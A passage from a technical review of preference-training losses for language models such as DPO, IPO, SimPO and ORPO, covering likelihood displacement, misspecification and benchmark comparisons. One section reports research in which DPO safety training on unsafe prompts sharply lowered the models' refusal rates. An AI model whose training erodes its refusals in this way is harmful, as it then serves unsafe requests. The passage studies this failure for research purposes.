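Kim and colleagues then tested whether RePO already learns that a finished solution is better than an unfinished one. They cut between 16 and 80 tokens from the end of correct solutions, labelled the shortened versions as rejected and added 30,000 such pairs to the training data. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.6% to 77.7% for DPO but hardly changed for RePO (80.5% to 80.3%). They conclude that RePO already contains the preference that DPO had to learn from extra data. However, DPO without these pairs scored 77.3% with the same base model in their main comparison, so much of DPO's apparent gain may come from differences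 in training runs or settings.

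## Why results about the best policy can miss what training does

The derivations of the DPO loss describe the policy that minimizes the loss, given enough data and a model that can represent any policy. In practice, developers train a limited model on a finite set of preference pairs, change its parameters in small steps and stop after a few passes through the data. Several policies may have the same loss, and the model may be unable to represent the best of them. A proof about the minimum is therefore not enough to predict what the trained model will do.

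### Preferred responses that become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so training can lower it without making preferred responses more probable. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected responses 10% probability each, and all other responses the remaining 80%. With log-ratios of +2 and −3, the preferred response rises to 74% and the rejected one falls to 0.5%. With log-ratios of −5 and −10, the preferred response falls to 0.07%, the rejected one falls almost to zero, and other responses take up more than 99.9%. The gap is 5 in both cases, so both policies have the same loss.

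Several research groups saw preferred responses become less probable during DPO training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and defined it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while training lowers the loss. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

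### What one training step does

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, work out how one small step on a single pair changes each probability. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$, so the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to

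$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l.$$

If $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$, the step changes the preferred response's log-probability by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected response's by −3, so the margin grows even though both responses become less probable.

Displacement cannot happen on a single pair if every response has its own adjustable score, as the derivations assume, because the expression then equals $1-\pi(y_w|x)+\pi(y_l|x)$, which is never negative. Displacement on one pair therefore requires responses to share parameters. It also requires the rejected response's gradient $g_l$ to be longer than $g_w$, because the expression cannot be negative otherwise.

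Jian and colleagues also state that the difference between the two probabilities never shrinks, but this is true of the ratio, not the difference. If the two responses in the example start at 50% and 1%, a small step lowers the preferred response's probability by about 17 times as many percentage points as the rejected one's, so the difference shrinks.

In a test with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, the preferred response slowly became more probable and then less so, and the sign of the expression changed accordingly. Jian and colleagues then trained on the question "11 × 12 = ?", with five correct answers as preferred and five incorrect ones as rejected. The model's most likely output before this training was in neither group, but it also became more probable. They argue that displaced probability generally goes to the outputs that were already most likely, though one arithmetic question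 is little evidence for that.

### Similar pairs and the reference model

Arka Pal and colleagues, who developed the DPO variant DPOP, suggested in 2024 that pairs of nearly identical responses cause displacement. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), they had seen DPO lose accuracy on pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one response into the other. If they are right, displacement should be worst where the edit distance is smallest.

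Rafailov and colleagues pointed instead to the reference model. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The average log-ratio of responses sampled from the reference model is negative whenever the policy differs from that model. If the reference model gives two responses 50% each and training changes this to 80% and 20%, the average log-ratio is −0.22. Developers often train the reference model to imitate the preferred responses before DPO. The preferred responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so their log-ratios should fall on average.

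If this account is right, displacement should disappear when developers skip the imitation step. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on their summarisation model. With the imitation step, the log-ratios of both preferred and rejected responses fell. Without it, the average showed no clear trend, and the log-ratios of preferred responses stayed above zero.

The experiment is good evidence that the reference model matters, but the equation explains only part of the effect. It holds for any loss that changes the model, and it doesn't show which pairs are responsible. It also constrains only an average. If the reference model already gives the preferred answer 99% of the time, the probability of that answer could rise to nearly 100% while the probabilities of all the others fell.

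### Overlapping representations

Razin and colleagues removed most of the suspected causes by using DPO to train a model on a single prompt with one preferred token and one rejected token. The prompts came from a dataset in which a model answers whether it agrees with a statement. The preferred token became less probable in every run. The table shows the largest fall in its probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

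| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", and Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | another spelling of "no", and Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other spellings of "no", and yes, Yeah |

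These models had first learned to imitate the preferred tokens, but Razin and colleagues found similar results in models without that step. Displacement therefore doesn't require long responses, several training pairs or a reference model trained on preferred answers, although each of these may make it worse.

The explanation starts with how a model scores possible next tokens. The model represents the text so far as a vector, called a hidden embedding, and scores each token by taking the dot product of that embedding with the token's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which raises the score of any token whose vector points the same way.

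A toy version with one number per token shows how an opposite answer can become more probable. The numbers are 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The hidden embedding is a single number that starts at 0, so each token has a probability of one third. The number for "No" minus the number for "Never" is +1, so training raises the hidden embedding. When it reaches 1, "No" has fallen to 11% and "Never" to 4%, while "Yes" has risen to 84%. "No" is now 2.7 times as probable as "Never", as the loss requires.

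For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings at every token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums for the preferred and rejected responses, their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This score is the expression for a single training step with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score should mean a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The full theorem gives each pair of tokens its own coefficient, which the score simplifies by setting them all to 1.

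Developers can calculate the CHES score before training, so they can use the theory to make predictions about particular pairs. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a general dataset by this score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. In all the models they tried, the probability of preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. When they ranked the pairs by edit distance instead, preferred responses became more probable in almost every group.

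That result counts against edit distance as a general explanation. It is weaker evidence about the nearly identical pairs that Pal and colleagues analysed, which are probably rare in a general dataset. The CHES score also partly reflects length, because high-scoring pairs often have a longer rejected response. Razin and colleagues did not compare the score with length alone, so length may account for some of the score's success.

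They also showed that displacement can do harm. They had two chat models each generate two answers to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as preferred, and trained the models with DPO. On more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so they used a separate reward model to choose the preferred one. Although the training was meant to make the models refuse, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B.

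Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the fall. Adding a term that rewards the preferred response's probability, like the one in DPOP, also prevented it, but refusal rates rose less than with the filtered data. The main comparison did not include training on a random 5% of the pairs, so training on less data may explain part of the benefit.

### The choice of divergence

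*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces displacement to the KL penalty. It shows that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the data, so nothing penalizes moving probability to any other response.

Let $t$ be a response's new probability divided by its reference probability, and $r$ its reward. Let $R$ be the highest reward of any response outside the data, and suppose that $R$ is at least as high as the rewards inside it. Setting the derivative of the new goal to zero gives

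$$t = e^{-1-(R-r)/\beta} \le \frac1e \approx 0.37.$$

Every response in the data, including the preferred ones, loses at least 63% of its probability. If $R$ is 0.2 above a preferred response's reward and $\beta=0.1$, that response keeps only 5% of its probability. The loss is the same as in the original derivation because the gap between the log-ratios of two responses is still their difference in reward divided by $\beta$. Two derivations of the same formula can therefore have different best policies, and minimising the loss does not determine which one a model approaches.

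The $1/e$ comes from the function $t\log t$, which defines the KL divergence and is lowest at $t=1/e$. Pipano and colleagues predict that a divergence whose function is lowest at 1 or above will reduce displacement, even with the same data and reference model. They chose $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at 1, and called the resulting loss SquaredPO. They trained Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries with DPO and with SquaredPO, and report that SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

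They present their condition as necessary for preventing displacement, but it is not sufficient. At $\beta=0.1$, the SquaredPO loss is lower for log-ratios of −5 and −10 than for +2 and −3. Changing the divergence also changes how strongly each pair affects training, which could explain some of the improvement.

The explanations can all be partly right because they concern different parts of the set-up. The account based on overlapping representations has the strongest support, since its scores identified the troublesome pairs before training. But it applies to any loss that depends only on the gap between log-probabilities, so it doesn't explain why changing the divergence would help. The divergence account doesn't explain why some pairs in a dataset are worse than others.

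### When the minimum itself is a bad policy

Displacement is a problem partly because the loss has many minimisers. Gopalan and colleagues studied the case where the loss has only one minimiser and training reaches it exactly, but the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the reward behind people's choices.

Each policy the model can represent implies a reward for every response. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO picks the policy whose implied choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair of responses appears in the data. If one of these policies matches all the true probabilities, the weights make no difference. Otherwise, the weights determine which pairs the model fits badly.

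Their example shows how much this matters. It has three responses, of which the second is the best, and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged and makes the average reward 1.0 before training. The unbalanced data contain 50 comparisons of the first response with the third and five of each other pair, while the balanced data contain ten of each pair.

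| Data | Loss | $\theta$ | Probability of best response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | DPO | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.895 |
| Unbalanced | IPO | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.969 |
| Balanced | DPO | −0.43 | 0.48 | 1.17 |
| Balanced | IPO | −0.10 | 0.37 | 1.03 |

The same people with the same preferences thus produce a better or worse model depending on which responses they compare. DPO's figures match the exact minimum of its average loss at $\beta=1$. Under that loss, with five comparisons of each of the other pairs, the average reward starts to fall once the data contain more than about 18 comparisons of the first response with the third. The reference model gives all three responses equal probability, so poor coverage doesn't cause the fall.

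Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to each response's score during training to compensate for what the model cannot represent. On both datasets, it reaches $\theta=-0.5$ and an average reward of 1.20. RLHF's optimum for this model at $\beta=1$ has a higher average reward, 1.42, with $\theta$ at about −1. AuxDPO relies on an approximation accurate only when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference model.

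Gopalan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. This is weaker evidence about misspecification than the example, because nobody knows the true rewards and the extra numbers could help in other ways. A more specific prediction is that AuxDPO should help when only a few of a model's parameters are trainable. They report a clear advantage in that setting, though AuxDPO often did better when all parameters were trainable too.

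Some kinds of misspecification would remain even with a larger model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, because the odds do not multiply along a chain as the Bradley–Terry model requires. Suppose people prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by three to one, but A to C by only three to one. The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to log 2 + log 3 − log 3, or about 0.69, instead of the zero that the model requires, even though the ranking is consistent.

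Wills and colleagues average the square of this sum over random triples of responses and call the result triangle-curl. They prove an upper bound on how much the best achievable DPO loss exceeds the loss of an unrestricted predictor. One part of the bound depends on the model's capacity and the other on triangle-curl, and a larger model can shrink only the first.

Wills and colleagues also connect the loss to behaviour by measuring how often training raises the odds of the response people prefer relative to the other one. If the average loss is within 0.02 of the lowest possible value, this rate is within 20 percentage points of its maximum. But the guarantee covers only relative odds, and they note that both responses may still become less probable.

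### A prediction made in advance

Researchers explained likelihood displacement after observing it. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024, first posted in October 2023), Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues used theory to identify a different problem before testing it on language models.

Their framework, ΨPO, replaces reward with a function $\Psi$ of people's preferences. The developer looks for the policy that maximises

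$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y'|x)\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that supplied the responses for comparison and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. To recover DPO, let $\Psi$ be the log-odds, $\Psi(q)=\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of $y$ over $y'$ are $r(x,y)-r(x,y')$. Averaging over $y'$ leaves the reward of $y$ minus a constant, so the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. This is agreement about the minimiser, not about the formula of the loss.

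Written this way, DPO has a clear weakness when preferences are close to certain. Raising a preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so the best policy never gives the rejected response, however large the weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty is.

People's preferences are rarely unanimous, but they often look unanimous in small samples. If 80% of people prefer a response, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time, and with only one label, the preference always looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore expected DPO to overfit its data, and RLHF to overfit less because developers regularise the reward model and its rewards stay finite.

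Their remedy is to use $\Psi(q)=q$, which cannot exceed 1. The result is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), and its loss for one pair is, up to scaling,

$$\left(h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

IPO's target for the gap between the log-ratios is 5 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.5 at $\beta=1$. If the reference model is equally likely to produce either of two responses and everyone prefers the same one, IPO's best policy produces the preferred response 99% of the time at $\beta=0.1$, 62% at $\beta=1$ and 51% at $\beta=10$. DPO's best policy produces it 100% of the time at every value of $\beta$.

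### The bandit tests

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the prediction on bandits, which are simple choice problems. Theirs had three or four actions and no prompts. In one test, the data contained three comparisons: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. They trained each policy for 18,000 steps and repeated the experiment ten times at each of several values of $\beta$. In every run, DPO ended up choosing A every time. IPO stayed close to the even reference policy when the penalty was strong.

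They report that DPO also drives an action's probability to zero if it never wins a comparison. But the data they list for this test contain only one win for A over B and one for B over A. The reference policy already minimises the DPO loss on those data, so training on them should not lower the third action's probability. The list is probably a misprint.

In the test with four actions, the fourth action beats each of the others 75% of the time, while the first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the other two. At $\beta=0.1$, IPO favoured the fourth action and DPO reportedly favoured the first. But if every pair appears equally often, the minimum of the DPO loss ranks actions by their average win rate, which is 75% for the fourth and about 50% for the first. The reported difference must therefore come from the sampling of comparisons or from training.

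The first test confirms the prediction, but under conditions far from a language model's. Each action has its own score, so the test leaves out the shared parameters that cause displacement on single pairs. Training also runs long enough to bring the policy close to the minimum. DPO's weight on a pair falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.007 at a margin of 5, so a developer who stops after a few passes may end up with a policy still near the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial remedy and leave experiments on language models to future work.

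IPO fixes only the problem its inventors predicted. Its target sets the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred responses. At $\beta=0.1$ that gap is 5, so log-ratios of +2 and −3 meet the target exactly, but so do −5 and −10, which make both responses less likely than they were under the reference model. Razin and colleagues found that training with IPO can also cause displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less likely.

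*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that IPO's best policy also depends on which responses people compare. When the reference policy gives every response the same probability, IPO ranks responses by their average win rate against the sampled ones. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. If all three are equally common in the data, B averages 63% and A averages 57% (counting a response against itself as half a win), so IPO ranks B first even though people prefer A to B. If A and B each make up 45% of the responses and C only 10%, A comes first with 56% against 51%. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed way of sampling avoids such errors for all preferences, although IPO always ranks responses correctly when choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

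Many developers now train in rounds, where each model generates responses for training the next and sometimes replaces the reference model. Chen and colleagues prove that, under some settings, training this way with IPO makes the policy swing back and forth when preferences are cyclic, or collapse onto a few responses when they are consistent. They find similar behaviour for DPO. IPO's penalty limits how far the policy moves in one round, but if the reference model is updated between rounds, the policy can move further in total.

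## What controlled comparisons of preference losses have found

Proofs about the best policy don't show which loss will train the best model, so researchers have to train models and compare them. Papers that propose a new loss usually report that it outperforms existing ones. Two studies from 2026 instead compared many published losses within one code base. Their results for a loss called SimPO differ sharply, and a single setting may explain much of the difference.

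### The SimPO and ORPO losses

SimPO and ORPO both do without a reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, point out that a trained model writes text using only its own probabilities, whereas DPO trains its log-ratios. They looked at training pairs in which their DPO model gave the preferred response the higher log-ratio. In almost half of these, the rejected response still had the higher average log-probability per token. SimPO therefore uses this average, written $a(y)$, as the score:

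$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w)-a(y_l)]-\gamma\big),\qquad a(y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y|x)}{|y|}.$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $\gamma$ is the target margin. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −80, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −60. The rejected response is more probable as a whole, but the averages per token are −0.8 for the preferred response and −1.2 for the rejected one, so the preferred response has the higher score. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.8-1)$, or 0.80.

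Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's two new parts, the target margin and the division by length, one at a time, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The full method won 21.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for answer length, while DPO won 15.1%. SimPO's win rate fell to 16.8% without the margin and to 11.9% without the division by length. Dividing by length mattered more, and models trained without it wrote long, repetitive answers.

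ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary supervised training on the preferred response. Let $p(y)$ be the exponential of a response's average log-probability per token. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right).$$

In the same example, $p$ is 0.45 for the preferred response and 0.30 for the rejected one. The supervised term is 0.80 and the preference term is 0.42, so the loss is 1.22 at $\lambda=1$. *ORPO* (2024) justifies using odds by arguing that a ratio of probabilities would lower the probability of rejected responses too much while the model is still learning the task from examples.

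### Tuning each loss separately

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each loss, usually with four learning rates, and reported the best result.

To compare ORPO with other losses on equal terms, researchers moved its supervised term into a separate first stage of training and multiplied its log-odds by an adjustable $\beta$. The first change raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. They changed ASFT, a similar loss, in the same way.

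The table shows the best results in four of their tests. The first column gives win rates against human-chosen summaries, the next two give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Loss | Summaries, Llama 3B (%) | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B (%) | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B (%) | Mathematics, Qwen 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
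| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

No loss beat DPO consistently. In the third column, the first four losses score within 1.5 points of one another, with a standard error of about 0.8 on each score.

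Tuning probably explains part of SimPO's original advantage over DPO. Meng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same two datasets, and SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 7.5 on Arena-Hard. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiment, with a slightly newer Llama model, the gaps were 0.8 and 2.5 points. DPO worked best in that experiment with a $\beta$ of 0.003, but the smallest value Meng and colleagues tried was 0.01. Meng and colleagues had warned that earlier papers may have tuned their baselines too little.

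The best of many runs may have scored highest by luck. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained one model for each combination of settings and appear to have chosen the best using the same benchmarks they report. They also give the average of each loss's three best runs. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ORPO has the highest single score, but its three-run average is 25.7%, below DPO's 26.2%. The order of the top four losses is therefore not reliable.

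### Comparing pairs or scoring single responses

A clearer difference separates the first four losses in the table from the last four. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between two scores. The other four are pointwise, meaning that they push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. ASFT, for example, uses the same log-odds score $s$ as ORPO in the loss

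$$-\log\sigma(\beta s_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta s_l).$$

With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the pairwise losses scored an average of 5.1 points higher than the pointwise losses on AlpacaEval 2. Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Eight losses can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so if the grouping is irrelevant, a perfect separation in the predicted direction has a probability of 1/70, or 0.014, which is the lowest p-value this test can give. Results for the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed.

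The two groups also differ in other ways, and Cal-DPO contains a pairwise term, so comparing losses that use the same score is a cleaner test. ORPO, which is pairwise, beat the pointwise ASFT by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-parameter model and by 2.0 points on mathematics with the 14-billion-parameter model. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from each of two other scores. The pairwise versions did better on mathematics by 2.4 and 0.9 points at 14 billion parameters, but by only 0.2 and 0.3 points at 7 billion.

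Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. Adding the same amount to both scores for a prompt changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. A pointwise loss therefore also trains the level of the scores for each prompt, which has no effect on their order. If this is right, the difference in performance between the two kinds of loss should disappear when a model has capacity to spare or too little to adjust the levels.

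Gorbatovski and colleagues found this pattern in very small networks trained on artificial data. Pairwise losses had an advantage only when the data gave some prompts higher scores than others, and the advantage disappeared in networks with more than four hidden units. The language models fit part of this pattern. On the same task, the pairwise advantage was larger for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model than for the 3-billion one, and larger for the 14-billion Qwen model than for the 7-billion one. But they did not find a model large enough for the advantage to disappear again on that task. They point to summarization, where most losses scored about the same, but that is a different, easier task.

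A pairwise loss can also fall while both responses become less probable, which is how likelihood displacement occurs. Even so, pairwise losses did as well as pointwise ones or better on these benchmarks.

### Twenty losses with fixed settings

Li compared 20 losses, including DPO, by training Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters on preference pairs that the models had generated from the GSM8K training problems. Li ran each loss with five random seeds and used the same data, optimiser and learning rate for every run. The table shows GSM8K test accuracy for the five highest-scoring losses, DPO and the two lowest. Each p-value comes from a comparison with DPO.

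| Loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6 | 1.5 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2 | 1.6 | 0.093 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | below 0.0001 |

If all 19 alternatives were equal to DPO and the tests were independent, there would be a 23% chance of at least one p-value as low as ORPO's. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.0026. Only SimPO's difference from DPO met this threshold, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse.

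Li concludes that changes to the loss bring negligible gains. But ORPO led DPO by 4.1 points, with an uncorrected 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 6.9, calculated from the reported means and standard deviations. Results varied so much between runs that ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected test. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, a less strict correction, limits the expected share of findings that are false. At a limit of 10%, it would count ORPO and DPOP as better than DPO, and AlphaPO and SimPO as worse.

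The study had little power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real difference. Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations. The power to detect 0.8 standard deviations is actually about 20% before the correction and about 2% after it. To reach 80%, Li would have needed 26 seeds per loss without the correction and about 50 with it. A 1-point difference would be even harder to detect, because it is less than half of DPO's standard deviation. The results therefore can't show that the losses are equally good.

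Both top losses reward the preferred response's own probability, ORPO through its supervised term and DPOP through its extra penalty. In Li's main comparison, supervised training alone scored 54.4% and DPO scored 49.1%. Meng and colleagues had also found that ORPO preserved more of a model's mathematical ability than most losses did, and they suspected that its supervised term was the reason. This evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the view that training on this task works better when preferred responses don't become less probable.

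### Whether the settings handicapped SimPO

Li says each of the 20 losses used its published default settings. But the study lists $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$ for SimPO, while Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5. SimPO scored 38.7% in Li's main comparison and 38.2% in the one with 20 losses, so both comparisons probably used the listed values.

A $\beta$ of 0.1 has a different effect in SimPO than in DPO, because DPO multiplies it by the log-ratio of a whole response, which adds up over hundreds of tokens, while SimPO multiplies it by the average log-probability per token. SimPO reaches its target when the averages for the preferred and rejected responses differ by $\gamma/\beta$. This difference is 5 with Li's settings, so a typical token in the preferred response must be $e^5$, or 148, times as probable as one in the rejected response. In the four settings that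 Meng and colleagues used, the required ratio was between 1.1 and 2.2.

The settings also determine which pairs affect training most. SimPO weights each pair by $\sigma(\gamma-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the difference between the averages. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the weight falls from 0.73 at $d=0$ to 0.05 at $d=2$, so a pair has little effect on training once the model has learned it. With Li's settings, the weight falls only from 0.62 to 0.57 over the same range, so training keeps widening the gap between responses that the model already separates well.

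Gorbatovski and colleagues' search suggests how unfair a shared $\beta$ can be. On mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the best value was 0.1 for DPO but 20, the largest they tried, for SimPO. Li's choice of 0.1 matched the best value for DPO on a similar task but was 1/200 of the best value found for SimPO. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyses why SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are hard to choose and replaces them with one setting that developers can calculate from the data.

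SimPO may still be somewhat worse than DPO at mathematics. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuned comparison, it scored lower than DPO on GSM8K by 4.0 points at 7 billion parameters and by 1.5 at 14 billion. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tuned SimPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, with $\beta$ between 2 and 10, and SimPO scored 1.6 points below DPO on GSM8K and 1 point below on average over 11 tests. These gaps are much smaller than Li's 11.5 points, but the models were also larger. Only a tuned run on Li's model could show how much of the 11.5-point gap comes from $\beta$.

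The same problem affects the comparison of SimPO and ORPO. Gaikwad's Opal algorithm treats the two as equivalent, but SimPO came last and ORPO first in Li's ranking, 15.7 points apart. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both and removed ORPO's supervised term, the gap on AlpacaEval 2 was only 0.6 points with the 8-billion-parameter model. Most of the difference in Li's results could therefore come from the supervised term and the settings, which are not part of Opal's canonical form.

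Li compares the result to an earlier one about image generators. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven losses for generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. It found no evidence that any of the losses consistently beat the baseline, a version from the original paper. But Lucic, Kurach and colleagues tuned every loss, and they concluded that tuning was necessary. They also recommended reporting the distribution of results over many runs instead of the best one. Li repeated runs without tuning the losses, while Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned them but ran each setting once.

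### The seed bug

Repeated runs with different random seeds should show how much results vary by chance. In Li's supervised and preference training, the seed was supposed to change the order of the training examples. But PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which sets that order, uses seed 0 unless the programmer supplies another, and Li's code did not. Every run therefore started from the same weights and saw the same examples in the same order, so DPO scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

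Li found the bug, corrected it and repeated the main comparison at 1.5 billion parameters. DPO then scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, all lower than the original result. SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. The order of the five methods stayed the same, but the spread among DPO, IPO and KTO grew from 1.2 to 3.2 points. But Li still puts the effect of the loss function at about 1 point in the paper's overall ranking of what matters.

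It is unclear how much the bug affected the comparison of 20 losses. Li reports that for 12 of them, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, and attributes this to the bug. Yet accuracy has a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points for every loss. Identical models should give identical answers, since the test always took the model's most probable next token. If the variation didn't come from training, the p-values don't measure how much results differ between training runs, which is the uncertainty that matters.

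### Changes across model sizes and tests

With 7-billion-parameter models, SimPO scored highest on GSM8K, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. Li describes this as a complete reversal caused by model size. The larger models were trained with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters, but LoRA had made little difference at 3 billion parameters.

SimPO's lead depends on the scoring rule. The main score requires answers in a set format. Under a rule that accepts other formats, DPO scored 85.0% and SimPO 81.0%, which put SimPO fourth of five methods. The reversal is therefore mostly due to formatting, as Li partly acknowledges. The 7-billion-parameter results also predate the seed correction, so the repeated runs provide no real estimate of chance variation.

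Formatting had an even larger effect at 3 billion parameters. The untrained model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. After supervised training, the strict score rose to 18.0% while the flexible score fell to 44.3%, and DPO showed the same pattern. Anyone who looked only at the strict scores would think this training had improved the model's mathematics.

The effect of the training method also depended on the test. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The GSM8K range runs from a reinforcement learning method at 58.0% to SimPO at 38.7%, so it does not compare preference losses alone. Without SimPO, it is 8.9 points. With 5,000 problems, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order of the methods there means little.

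Li infers that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training. But none of the models were trained on MATH. On three tests of general reasoning, the original model averaged 59.3%, and all six trained models scored within 0.3 points of that. The training hardly affected these abilities, so the results can't show whether the choice of loss would matter to a developer who trained a model to improve them.

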